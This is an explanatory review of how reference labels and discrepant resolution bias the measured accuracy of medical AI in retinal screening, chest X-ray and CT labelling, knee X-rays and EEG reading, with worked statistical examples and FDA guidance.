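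These dental figures should not be applied to the eye, because retinal photographs show retinopathy far better than X-rays show early bone loss, and IDx-DR scored at most about ten points lower when judged against richer imaging. A label that experts assign from the same image is adequate if a tool's makers claim only that it finds what an expert would see there, but not if they describe that agreement as detecting disease.

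### Approved eye devices and their labels today

Most AI devices for the eye are still tested against labels made from the same images the AI reads. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) identified 36 devices approved in Europe, Australia or the United States, and found no published evidence for seven of them. Studies of the other 29 used 167 datasets to measure diagnostic accuracy. Experienced graders typically labelled the same image the AI read, and only a small subset of labels came from a clinical examination or a different imaging protocol.

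One grader labelled the images in 17% of the datasets, two in 26%, and three or more in 25%. The number of graders was not reported for the remaining third. Some teams settled disagreements by discussion, others by vote or by asking a senior colleague. A few with a single grader sought a second opinion only where the grader and the AI disagreed, so the AI could influence its own reference labels. It could also do so in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, an evaluation of Google's model in Thailand, where some images never went to the specialist panel. If the AI and the local grader had agreed on a grade for one of those images, that grade became the label.

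Better reporting would at least let readers see such choices. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extended the main reporting standard for diagnostic studies to AI, after consultation with more than 240 people. Under *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, authors report who labelled the data, how experienced those people were and how they worked. They explain why they chose the reference standard and describe it in enough detail for others to repeat it. They also state whether the people applying it knew the AI's results, how the study handled indeterminate cases, and whether the data resemble the patients the tool is meant for.

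Alkhattab and Bokhary object that none of these items requires authors to say whether the label is independent of the AI's input. They are right, because a study can satisfy every item even if its graders read the same photographs as the AI, without seeing its output. A careful reader could usually find the problem from a full description of the reference standard, but a direct question would be harder to overlook.

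Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a descendant of the 2016 Google model in routine use, after it had screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. They drew random samples about once a quarter and analysed 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. Three American ophthalmologists graded and adjudicated each photograph. For severe or proliferative disease, the AI was 97.0% sensitive and 96.4% specific among gradable photographs. Only 3.7% of patients had disease this advanced, so the PPV was 50.7%. The AI understaged four patients with advanced disease, but graded them all as moderate, which was enough for a referral.

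This is strong evidence that the model still agrees with specialists after years of use, which few manufacturers have shown. Two features of the labels probably inflate the figures somewhat. Brant and colleagues left out images on which the three graders could not reach consensus, and those are likely to be hard for an AI too. The graders also worked from the AI's own photographs, so both would miss any disease beyond the edge of the picture. The AI gave no retinopathy grade for 20.9% of the photographs, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists.

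*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports that IDx-DR produced a result for only 555 of 875 patients (63.4%) enrolled at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. In the American trial, it did so for 96.1% of patients with a reference grade. The German staff did not dilate pupils or retake pictures that the AI had rejected, whereas the American staff did both, so much of the difference comes from how staff used the device.

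Hunfeld and colleagues compared the AI's grades with an ophthalmologist's examination through dilated pupils and with ophthalmologists' grades of the same photographs. The AI's grade matched the examination exactly in 54.2% of the patients it could grade, and was more severe in 41.0%. Some of those higher grades may be correct. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease that the research standard identified. But the AI's exact agreement with the ophthalmologists' photograph grades was no better, at 51.4%, so lesions missed during the examination are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

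## X-ray and CT: labels taken from reports, and expert review of disputed labels

Graders in the eye studies labelled each photograph for the research, but collections of chest images are usually too large for that. MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital, contains 377,110 chest X-rays, and CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital, contains 224,316. Radiologists had already written reports on these images for the patients' doctors, and software turned those reports into labels. Researchers now train chest AI on these labels and often measure its accuracy against them too.

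### How a report becomes a label

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual method and its weaknesses. One rule-based program, the CheXpert labeller, labelled both collections for 14 common findings. It searches the report text for words that name a finding, checks the surrounding words for negation or doubt, and combines the mentions into one label per finding.

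The rules sometimes fail on negation. In one MIMIC-CXR report, on a patient with a history of lymphoma and a new fever, the radiologist concluded "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the program labelled the X-ray as showing pneumonia. The word "pneumonia" appears twice in the report, once in the reason for the examination and once in the sentence that rules it out.

A modern language model is less likely to misread such a sentence, but it can't recover findings the radiologist left out of the report. Radiologists write reports to answer a doctor's question, so one looking for pneumonia may not mention a calcified artery. Labelling software often treats an unmentioned finding as absent, and an AI's correct detection of the calcification is then counted as a false positive.

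Collections also treat hedged phrases such as "cannot exclude effusion" differently. CheXpert keeps uncertain findings as a separate category, whereas ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health, often labels them as either present or absent. The same sentence can therefore count as disease in one study and as no disease in another, so an AI's measured accuracy depends partly on which rule the researchers chose.

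Radiologists also base their reports on information outside the image, such as the patient's history, earlier scans or a side view. If a radiologist suspects pneumonia partly because the patient has a fever, an AI that receives only the X-ray may be unable to match the label. Since one report covers all the images from a visit, a finding that is visible only from the side becomes a label on the frontal image too.

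### Two radiologists check the labels

Rafferty and Rajan asked two board-certified radiologists to check 120 images from each collection, 20 for each of six labels. For every image, the radiologists recorded whether they agreed with the label and, if not, what they would have put instead.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR: reader 1, reader 2 | CheXpert: reader 1, reader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
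| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Fluid around the lung | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |
| All 120 images | 52%, 59% | 49%, 50% |

Both radiologists agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in each collection. The first radiologist saw pneumonia in only 45% of the MIMIC-CXR images labelled with it, so an AI that always gave that radiologist's answer would have an apparent sensitivity of 45% for pneumonia in that collection.

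The totals don't estimate how many labels are wrong in the whole collection, because the sample gave each label equal weight. Images with no finding, where agreement was high, are much more common than images labelled as lung cancer. Weighting each row by its share of the data Rafferty and Rajan used to train their own models raises agreement to 69% and 73% for MIMIC-CXR and to 55% and 57% for CheXpert. Some images in the most common classes had already been removed from those training data, so agreement across the full collections may be higher still.

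The lung cancer row probably understates how often the original labels were right. The original label was "lung lesion", which Rafferty and Rajan renamed "lung cancer" on a radiologist's advice. Many lesions are benign, so a reader could reject "lung cancer" on an image that was correctly labeled "lung lesion".

Some of the other disagreements also concern unclear images more than wrong labels. On about one image in five (24 in MIMIC-CXR and 23 in CheXpert), one radiologist accepted the label and the other rejected it. In most of these cases, the radiologist who rejected it saw nothing abnormal or could not make out the finding. For example, the original report on a woman with broken ribs describes a small amount of fluid around the lung. One radiologist agreed, and the other found no abnormality. The radiologist who wrote the report had a side view as well as the frontal one.

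Both radiologists rejected roughly a third of the labels in MIMIC-CXR and two-fifths in CheXpert, though the published counts don't reconcile exactly. For every image on which at least one radiologist rejected the label, Rafferty and Rajan checked the original report. In CheXpert, the report supported the radiologist's alternative in 64 of 70 cases and the label in five. In MIMIC-CXR, it supported the alternative in 61 cases, the label in eight and neither in five, a total of 74, although the paper gives the number of images as 71. Most of the rejected labels therefore contradicted the reports they came from. Software that reads the reports more accurately can correct those labels, but it can't resolve disagreements about what an image shows, such as whether a faint shadow is fluid.

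### GPT-5.4 rereads the CT reports

Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, tried this kind of rereading on CT-RATE, a large public collection of chest CT scans with reports and labels for 18 abnormalities. They used GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, to label 24,434 reports, then compared its labels with the existing ones. They instructed it to mark unmentioned findings as absent and hedged findings as present, and to infer nothing from the patient's circumstances.

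The two sets of labels matched in 96.4% of 439,812 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.88. Enlarged lymph nodes were the exception, with 79.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.31. They accounted for almost a third of all disagreements.

A radiology fellow and a board-certified radiologist then checked a sample of 200 disputed labels against the reports, 100 about lymph nodes and 100 from the other 17 categories. In half of each group, only GPT-5.4 had marked the abnormality as present, and in the other half, only CT-RATE had. The reviewers agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 lymph-node disputes (92%) and 72 of 97 disputes from the other categories (74%), excluding four cases in which both labels were defensible.

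These percentages show which set of labels fits the reports better, but not how accurate either set is. Outside the lymph-node category, the two sets disagreed on about 26 labels in every 1,000. If GPT-5.4 was right on 74% of those, it was right on 19 and CT-RATE on seven, so GPT-5.4 made about 12 fewer errors per 1,000 labels. On the other 974 labels, the two were either both right or both wrong. If they were right on all 974, GPT-5.4 was 99.3% accurate and CT-RATE 98.1%. If they were wrong on 100 of them, the accuracies fall to 89.3% and 88.1%, but the reviewers would still have sided with GPT-5.4 in 74% of disputes.

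Disputed labels can still set an upper limit on accuracy. For lymph nodes, the sets disagreed on 206 of every 1,000 labels, and CT-RATE was wrong on about 189 of those. At most about 81% of its lymph-node labels were therefore correct by the reviewers' standard.

Yamagishi and colleagues warn against reading the disputed samples as estimates of overall accuracy, which they measured separately. The radiologists labelled 100 randomly chosen reports for all 18 abnormalities, whether or not the two sets of labels agreed. Against these 1,800 labels, CT-RATE was 97.6% accurate and GPT-5.4 was 98.4% accurate, with overlapping margins of error. GPT-5.4 was right in three-quarters of the disputes, but its overall accuracy was less than one percentage point higher. It missed slightly more of the reported abnormalities, with a sensitivity of 94.4% compared with 96.3% for CT-RATE.

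All these figures measure how well the labels match the report text, since nobody looked at the scans again. Many of the lymph-node disputes were also about definitions. CT-RATE had often labelled nodes as enlarged where the radiologist had mentioned only small ones, a few millimetres across. The paper does not say that the reviewers were blinded to which label came from GPT-5.4, so a preference for the newer labels could have influenced some close calls.

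### Rescoring an AI after experts settle the disputes

In discrepant resolution, researchers settle the disputed labels and then recalculate an AI's sensitivity and specificity as if all the labels were now correct.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a disease. The AI is 90% sensitive and 90% specific. The reference is 90% sensitive and 98% specific, and its errors are independent of the AI's. The expected numbers are as follows.

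| AI | Reference | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Positive | 81 | 1.8 |
| Flags | Negative | 9 | 88.2 |
| Does not flag | Positive | 9 | 16.2 |
| Does not flag | Negative | 1 | 793.8 |

Before any review, 108 patients have a reference label of diseased, and the AI flags 82.8 of them. The AI's apparent sensitivity is 76.7%, far below the true 90%, mainly because 18 of the 108 are actually healthy.

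An expert who never makes a mistake now reviews the 122 or so disputed cases. The expert finds the disease in nine of the patients flagged only by the AI, and rules it out in 16.2 of those labeled diseased only in the reference. The corrected reference has 100.8 positive patients, and the AI flags 91.8 of them. Apparent sensitivity rises to 91.1%, and apparent specificity rises from 89.1% to 90.2%.

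Both figures are still slightly too high, because the expert reviewed only the patients on whom the AI and the reference disagreed. One diseased patient whom both missed still counts as healthy, and 1.8 healthy patients whom both called diseased still count as correct detections. If the AI and the reference make errors independently, the effect is small, and the rescored figures are much closer to the truth than the original ones.

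The result is very different if the AI and the reference tend to miss the same patients, for example because early disease barely shows on the scan. In the table below, only the overlap between their misses changes. Each still misses ten of the 100 diseased patients, so the AI's true sensitivity is always 90%.

| Diseased patients whom both miss | Apparent sensitivity before review | Apparent sensitivity after review |
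|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent errors) | 76.7% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 81.3% | 95.8% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the AI misses one in ten diseased patients, but a study with a perfect expert reports no misses. As the overlap increases, fewer of the missed patients reach the expert.

A short formula shows that the bias always runs in the same direction when the expert is perfect. Let TP and FN be the numbers of diseased patients whom the AI truly detects and misses. Let s be the number of diseased patients whom both the AI and the reference miss, and f the number of healthy patients whom both call diseased. After the review,

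Apparent sensitivity = (TP + f) / (TP + f + FN − s)

True sensitivity is TP / (TP + FN). Shared false alarms add equally to the numerator and denominator, and shared misses reduce the denominator, so neither can lower the measured sensitivity. Measured specificity is (TN + s) / (TN + s + FP − f), where TN is the number of healthy patients correctly left unflagged, FP is the number wrongly flagged, s is the number of shared misses and f is the number of shared false alarms. It can't fall below the true value either.

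### The chlamydia dispute and the FDA's guidance

Statisticians argued over this practice in the 1990s, when laboratories were introducing DNA tests for chlamydia. The established reference was culture (growing the bacteria from a sample), which missed many infections. When a DNA test found one of these, the result counted as a false positive. To correct for this, researchers retested the samples on which the two methods disagreed and changed the labels. In *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, Hadgu (1996) objected that this retesting biased estimates of sensitivity and specificity upwards, even when a perfect test settled the disagreements.

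The US regulator, FDA, later took the same position in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution". Its example with 220 patients compares a new test with an imperfect older one, and the last column gives the patients' true condition.

| New test | Older test | Patients | Of whom diseased |
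|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The new test detects 44 of the 51 diseased patients, so its true sensitivity is 86.3%. Measured against the older test, it detects 40 of 44, or 90.9%. After a perfect test settles the nine disagreements between the two tests, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46, or 97.8%. Here the review moves the estimate further from the truth, because six of the new test's seven misses are among the 171 patients whom nobody retested.

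The guidance adds that settling the disagreements by coin flip would also improve the apparent agreement. In the example with 1,000 patients and independent errors, coin flips would raise the AI's apparent sensitivity to 91.3% and its apparent specificity to 94.3%, both higher than with the perfect expert. An improvement after review therefore doesn't show that the reviewers were right, because any method of settling disputes can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse.

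When a test is compared with something other than an accepted reference standard, the FDA also recommends reporting "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. They are calculated the same way, but the names don't imply that the comparison labels are correct.

The share of disputes that a test gets right is a poor guide to its accuracy, as published evaluations of infection tests show. In *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system*, a further test confirmed the new system's result in 34 of 52 disputes (65%). Yet the system found only 34 of 44 chlamydia infections, a sensitivity of 77%, even after the labels were corrected. In *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test*, DNA sequencing confirmed the new test's chlamydia result in only three of 11 disputed urine samples, but the test's reported sensitivity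 after review was 100%. The errors found were all false positives, which lower specificity rather than sensitivity.

Discrepant resolution was meant to solve a real problem. If a new test is better than the reference, leaving the labels unchanged makes it look worse than it is. *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* evaluated a DNA test against an antibody stain whose sensitivity ranged from 61% to 92% in different laboratories. After a second method settled the disagreements, the DNA test's specificity rose from 88.6% to 93.6% and its PPV from 71.0% to 84.3%. Part of that rise probably came from correcting wrong labels, because the stain misses some infections. Discrepant resolution also reduces the expert's work. In the example with 1,000 patients, the expert reviews about 122 cases instead of all 1,000.

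The defence works if the two tests make independent errors and the expert is nearly always right. But we can't tell from the disputes alone whether the errors are independent, because shared errors never become disputes. Reviewing only disputed labels makes more sense for cleaning a dataset than for scoring a test. If reviewers correct 91 wrong labels, the dataset has 91 fewer errors, however many shared errors remain. Yamagishi and colleagues used their disputes this way and found that CT-RATE's definition of enlarged lymph nodes needed attention.

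Chatbot evaluations now select cases in the same way. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical experts and fact-checkers judge 834 passages from chatbot answers to medical questions. In 95% of these, the first annotators had disagreed with one another or with a language model judge. Cecil and Freedman say that accuracy scores calculated from these judgments are relative to the reference they built and are not unbiased estimates. When two medical experts judged the same disputed passage, they agreed 81% of the time on whether it contained an error, but this was about what chance would produce because they marked nearly every passage as wrong.

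### Reviewing a sample of the agreements as well

The FDA's remedy is to apply the reference standard either to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, or to a random sample of all patients. The usual formulas don't apply to the first option, because disputed cases are overrepresented among those reviewed. Each reviewed agreement must be weighted to represent the unreviewed ones, so if the expert reviews half of the agreements, each one counts twice.

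In the example where the AI and the reference both miss six patients, they agree on about 888 cases, about 88 positive and 800 negative. The expert reviews all 112 disagreements and a random half of the agreements. On average, the reviewed negative agreements include three of the six missed patients, and each counts twice because only half the agreements are reviewed. The estimated number of diseased patients is then 100, of whom the AI flags 90, so the estimated sensitivity equals the true 90%.

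That requires about 556 expert reviews, more than half as many as a full review. Reviewing only a tenth of the agreements would take far fewer, but such a sample would include none of the six missed patients more than half the time. The study would then report a sensitivity close to 96%, as if nobody had checked the agreements. When the disease is rare, finding shared misses takes a large sample, or one that draws more heavily on the cases most likely to contain them.

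The 100 random reports in the CT-RATE study included labels on which CT-RATE and GPT-5.4 agreed, so they can be used to roughly estimate how many errors the two sets of labels shared. Among the 1,800 labels, CT-RATE had about 43 errors and GPT-5.4 about 29. If the two disagreed on 65 of these labels, as their overall rate of disagreement suggests, they shared only three or four errors. The estimate covers only mistakes in reading the reports. When a radiologist overlooked something on the scan, both sets of labels could match the report and still be wrong.

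### Regrading every image: the knee X-ray experiment

The panel in the knee X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues regraded all 50 images, including the 35 on which the AI agreed with the public label. It changed 17 of those 35 labels, two to arthritic and 15 to indeterminate. Reviewing only the disputed labels would therefore have missed 17 of the panel's 28 changes.

The students' gain from AI help was only about half as large on the 27 images that the panel found clear as on all 50 images scored against the public labels. In the sessions with AI help, each student answered before and after seeing the AI's prediction, so the two answers can be compared to see where the gain came from.

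On the 23 indeterminate images, 116 answers changed to match the public label after students saw the AI's prediction, and 26 changed away from it, a net gain of 7.7 points. On the 27 clear images, 68 changed to match the label and 33 changed away from it, a net gain of 2.5 points. The AI was trained on public labels of the same kind, so it moved students towards the public label mostly on images where the panel thought no answer was clear.

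Leaving out 23 of the 50 images accounts for much of the drop in benefit, because the gain on the 27 clear images was also small and not distinguishable from chance when scored against the public labels. The drop therefore doesn't show that correcting the labels removed the benefit on the clear images. For this reason, Baltay and colleagues also analysed all 50 images under two further rules. The benefit of AI help disappeared when they counted every indeterminate knee as healthy. When they counted them all as arthritic, a small gain remained, but it could have been due to chance. The FDA suggests a similar pair of calculations for tests that return equivocal results.

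The scale runs from 0 to 4, and grade 1 means doubtful arthritis. Baltay and colleagues chose only images with a public grade of 0 or of 2 and above, so any panel grade of 1 necessarily differed from the public label. The panel also graded more severely on average, at 1.43 compared with 1.22 for the public labels, perhaps only because it set the boundaries between grades differently.

The panel's three readers also didn't agree well with one another before they met. Their agreement was slight on the five-point scale, and their kappa was only 0.38 on the simpler question of whether a knee was arthritic, although 84% of their grades were within one step of each other. They didn't use a fixed rule to settle disagreements, and images with identical sets of independent grades sometimes received different consensus grades. If the same readers had met a second time, they might not have called the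 same 23 images indeterminate.

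## Routine EEG: neurologist consensus checked against recorded attacks

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Neurologists often order one when a patient has had attacks that might be epileptic. A routine recording lasts about 20 minutes and rarely catches an attack, so whoever reads it looks for epileptiform discharges, which are brief spikes or sharp waves that many people with epilepsy produce between seizures.

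A discharge supports a diagnosis of epilepsy but doesn't prove it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for automated detection of interictal epileptiform discharges*, point out that discharges can also occur in people who have no seizures. Kural, Jing and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate identification of EEG recordings with interictal epileptiform discharges*, cite evidence that about one in six patients with focal epilepsy, in which seizures start in one part of the brain, have no discharges even during long-term monitoring.

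Healthy brains also produce harmless sharp waves, as do muscle movements and loose electrodes. Mistaking these for epileptic discharges is called over-reading, and according to Kural and colleagues it is the most common cause of false diagnoses of epilepsy. They cite estimates that a third of the patients epilepsy centres see for drug-resistant seizures don't have epilepsy. These patients may have to give up driving or a career and take drugs they don't need, while their real condition goes untreated.

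### How often experts agree about discharges

The best-known program for reading routine EEGs is SCORE-AI, a neural network that Tveit, Aurlien and colleagues (2023) described in *Automated Interpretation of Clinical Electroencephalograms Using Artificial Intelligence*. It classifies recordings as normal or abnormal and sorts the abnormal ones into four categories: focal epileptiform, generalised epileptiform (with discharges across both sides of the brain), focal non-epileptiform and diffuse non-epileptiform.

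In one test of SCORE-AI, 11 experts independently read the same 100 recordings. NeurologyLive's *AI Model SCORE-AI Shows Clinical Utility in Reading Abnormal EEGs* reports that their agreement, measured with Gwet's AC1 (an alternative to kappa), was 0.90 for generalised discharges and between 0.63 and 0.72 for focal discharges, diffuse abnormalities and normal recordings. The article lists focal discharges a second time, at 0.50 to 0.59. This entry was probably meant to be other focal abnormalities, the only category missing from the article's list.

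These figures are higher than kappas would be, because AC1 stays high when a finding is rare. For two readers, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of cases they call positive. The imaginary readers who agreed on 90 of 100 cases and each labelled ten cases as diseased had a kappa of 0.44. For them, q is 0.1 and chance agreement is 0.18, so their AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.82, or 0.88.

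Li, Goldenholz and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Level Detection of Epilepsy Markers in EEG on Short and Long Timescales*, reused the 100 recordings, each with votes from up to 14 experts. At least three-quarters of the experts saw discharges in 25 recordings, and none did in 40. In the other 35, some experts saw discharges, but fewer than three-quarters.

Li and colleagues left out those 35 before testing SCORE-AI and their own program, SpikeNet2. On the remaining 65, both programs had an AUC above 0.99. SpikeNet2's AUC was only 0.888 on recordings from another collection, the Human Epilepsy Project. The collections differ in other ways, but leaving out the recordings that experts disagree on is bound to make a test easier.

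The Human Epilepsy Project also shows that finding discharges and diagnosing epilepsy are different tasks. It includes 143 recordings from adults newly diagnosed with focal epilepsy. If a recording has no discharges, the correct label is "negative", even though the patient has epilepsy.

### Three references for one program

Tveit and colleagues trained SCORE-AI on 30,493 recordings that 17 experts had annotated. They then tested it on three sets of recordings, each with a different reference.

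The first was the set of 100. ISRCTN's *Evaluation of autoSCORE* (2022), the study's trial registry entry, lists the experts' majority label as the reference. Comparing the program with that label can show whether it reads an EEG as most experts would, but not that it reads better than they do, because every departure from the majority counts as an error.

The second set held 9,785 recordings from Oslo University Hospital, which 14 experts had read during routine care. This set comes closest to a hospital's usual mix of patients. SCORE-AI's agreement with the clinical readings was 0.95 for generalised discharges, 0.74 for normal recordings and 0.64 to 0.87 for the other categories, where it was higher than the earlier agreement among the 11 experts.

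That result doesn't show that the program is more accurate than an expert. The registry describes the set of 100 as balanced, so abnormalities were probably rarer in Oslo, and this alone would raise AC1. Kural and colleagues also warn that readers trained in the same school can share a bias, and SCORE-AI may have learned that bias too.

For the third set, Tveit and colleagues used 60 recordings that Kural and colleagues had collected earlier. The reference for these came from video-EEG monitoring, in which a patient stays on camera with electrodes attached until a typical attack occurs, so doctors can see what the body and brain did during it. This gives epilepsy an outside reference, somewhat as autopsy does for dementia.

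### Sixty patients with recorded attacks

Of the 60 patients, 30 had epilepsy. The other 30 had attacks with other causes: 12 had psychogenic attacks, 10 had sleep disorders, 4 had movement disorders and 4 had fainted. Three experts and three older programs (Encevis, SpikeNet and Persyst) analysed a 20-minute recording from each patient, made between attacks. SCORE-AI later analysed the same recordings. The table gives each result as a count, with a 95% confidence interval calculated from it.

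| | Epilepsy patients flagged | Sensitivity | Other patients not flagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE-AI | 26 of 30 | 86.7% (69–96%) | 27 of 30 | 90.0% (73–98%) |
| Majority of three experts | 28 of 30 | 93.3% (78–99%) | 22 of 30 | 73.3% (54–88%) |
| Encevis | 29 of 30 | 96.7% (83–100%) | 5 of 30 | 16.7% (6–35%) |
| SpikeNet | 20 of 30 | 66.7% (47–83%) | 19 of 30 | 63.3% (44–80%) |
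| Persyst | 30 of 30 | 100% (88–100%) | 1 of 30 | 3.3% (0–17%) |

SCORE-AI was right about 53 patients and the experts about 50. It missed two more people with epilepsy than they did and wrongly flagged five fewer people without it. That difference of five is too small to prove that SCORE-AI is more specific. Even if it correctly cleared everyone the experts did and five more people, all five disagreements would favor the same side about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵) if the two were equally specific. Any other pattern of disagreement would be weaker evidence. Tveit and colleagues conclude only that the program's accuracy was similar to the experts'.

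The older programs had low specificity partly because they search for individual discharges, and a single false detection was enough to make a whole recording positive. Kural and colleagues explain that a program can therefore classify nearly all segments correctly and still misclassify the patient. A 20-minute recording contains 600 two-second segments, so a program that wrongly marks one segment in a recording with no discharges is still correct on about 99.8% of them.

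SpikeNet2 makes about nine false detections an hour when set to find 90% of discharges, compared with 52 for its predecessor. That is still about three in a 20-minute recording. If they occurred at random, only about 5% of discharge-free recordings of that length would have none. Li and colleagues therefore use a second model to classify the whole recording from the pattern of detection scores across it, rather than relying on a single detection.

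### Scoring the experts

The experts' majority wrongly flagged eight of the 30 patients without epilepsy, and nobody could have detected these errors from a consensus label alone. If the majority had been the reference, it would have labelled 36 patients positive, 28 of them correctly, and 24 negative, 22 of them correctly. The majority would have scored perfectly against its own labels. A program that correctly classified all 60 patients would have been charged with the experts' ten mistakes, giving it an apparent sensitivity of 28/36, or 78%, and an apparent specificity of 22/24, or 92%.

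An outside reference can also show whether a new way of reading EEGs is an improvement. Kural and colleagues had the same three experts read the recordings again, looking only at the waves that a program had marked. The experts judged these waves by six published criteria, such as how sharp a wave is and whether a slow wave follows it. The majority now cleared 28 of the 30 patients without epilepsy using Encevis's marks, and 29 using either SpikeNet's or Persyst's.

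The experts still identified 28 of the 30 patients with epilepsy when using Encevis, but 23 with Persyst and only 17 with SpikeNet. Kural and colleagues credit the criteria for the higher specificity, but the experts also saw fewer waves than before, so the study can't separate the two effects. The improvement would have looked like a loss if it had been scored against the experts' first readings, because at least six patients went from positive to negative.

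The outside reference depended partly on how experts read discharges. Two of the researchers marked the sharp waves in every recording. In a patient with epilepsy, a program's detection counted as correct only if it matched one of their marks in timing or in distribution across the scalp. Kural and colleagues also excluded patients who had inconclusive monitoring or both epileptic and non-epileptic attacks. The reference is therefore most reliable for clear-cut cases, although doctors also need help with unclear ones.

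### How the choice of recordings changes the figures

Kural and colleagues chose patients without epilepsy only if their recordings contained sharp waves that a reader might mistake for discharges, which makes the set a deliberately hard test of specificity. The recordings contained 79 such waves, most of them spiky fluctuations in the normal background rhythm.

Suppose that only a quarter of the non-epileptic patients in an ordinary clinic have such waves, and that neither SCORE-AI nor the experts ever flag the rest. SCORE-AI would wrongly flag 10% of that quarter, for an overall specificity of 97.5%. The experts would wrongly flag 26.7% of it, for a specificity of 93.3%. The gap in specificity would shrink from 17 percentage points to four.

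The selection of epilepsy patients, by contrast, made sensitivity too high, as Kural and colleagues acknowledge. Every patient with epilepsy had to have discharges in the 20-minute recording that matched the type or location of the recorded seizure. If one in six patients has no discharges and SCORE-AI flags 10% of those, its sensitivity for epilepsy falls from 86.7% to about 74%. The true figure for a routine EEG is probably lower still, because 20 minutes will miss discharges that long-term monitoring would catch. Of the 30 patients, 26 had temporal lobe epilepsy, so the set provides little evidence about other forms.

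People who quote the results can easily leave out these details. The review *Rewiring the brain* attributes SCORE-AI's 90% specificity to a "representative multicentre test set", but the figure comes from 60 specially selected patients at two Danish centres.

### The Montreal validation

Mansilla, Tveit and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability of electroencephalographic interpretation using artificial intelligence*, tested SCORE-AI, unchanged, on 104 patients from the Montreal Neurological Institute, which uses a different make of EEG equipment. Half the recordings were normal, and the rest were split equally among the four categories of abnormality. SCORE-AI was 92% accurate (95% interval 90–94%), and three experts who saw only the recordings were 94% accurate (92–96%).

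According to the ISRCTN protocol *AI for epilepsy classification* (2024), the researchers took the labels for normal and epileptiform recordings from the patients' recorded attacks. Other abnormalities don't cause attacks, so they took those labels from medical charts.

The published intervals are too narrow for 104 patients, since 92% accuracy in a group that size has an interval of roughly 85 to 97%. They fit 520 yes-or-no decisions, one for each of the five categories in each recording. If Mansilla and colleagues calculated accuracy that way, 92% is the share of correct decisions, and the share of patients whom SCORE-AI classified correctly could be lower.

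SCORE-AI misclassified four of 14 recordings that contained normal variants (harmless waves that resemble abnormal ones) and three of 38 that didn't. The two groups total 52, the number of normal recordings, so the errors were probably false alarms. The difference in error rates could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but it is what one would expect if normal variants lower specificity. Specificity would have been 71% if every normal recording had contained these variants, compared with 87% for the actual mix.

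The Montreal recordings were easier to classify than an ordinary clinic's. A neurologist selected segments that contained the abnormality matching the diagnosis, which raises sensitivity. The protocol also required patients without epilepsy to have a normal EEG between attacks, which raises specificity by excluding anyone with a misleading abnormality.

### The developers' financial interest

Tveit and Aurlien, listed first and second on the SCORE-AI paper, worked for Holberg EEG, the Norwegian company that developed the program and paid for the study's infrastructure. They also co-wrote the Montreal study, so its research team was not independent of the developers, although its patients were. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that the Montreal investigators declared no relevant conflicts of interest. The protocol did limit the company's influence, because Holberg ran the program without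 knowing the diagnoses and a Montreal researcher analysed the results.

The 60-patient study also had two authors with a stake in one of the older programs, Encevis, because they worked for the institute that makes it. Sándor Beniczky and Kural marked the sharp waves in that study. Beniczky was later the senior investigator on the SCORE-AI paper and a co-author of the Montreal study.

The EEG equipment maker Natus has since bought Holberg, according to *The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom*. Natus now offers the commercial version, autoSCORE, in its software, as HospiMedica reported in *AI Tool Automates EEG Analysis and Flags Clinically Relevant Abnormalities* (2026).

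### Tests on clinical recordings in 2025 and 2026

The FDA cleared version 2 of autoSCORE in April 2025, after a test that again used expert consensus as the reference. The agency's file, republished by the company Innolitics, describes 80 recordings from clinical care, half from long-term monitoring and half from patients wearing portable recorders. The test excluded intensive-care recordings, in which neurologists often disagree about seizures. Against the consensus of three experts, the program was 91.2% accurate at telling normal from abnormal recordings and 78.7% accurate for focal discharges.

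The program also marks the places where it detects an abnormality, and only 56% of its marks for focal discharges were correct by the experts' standard. The test doesn't show how many of these patients had epilepsy. The FDA cleared the program as an aid to reading EEGs, and the doctor must still review the recording and reach an independent conclusion.

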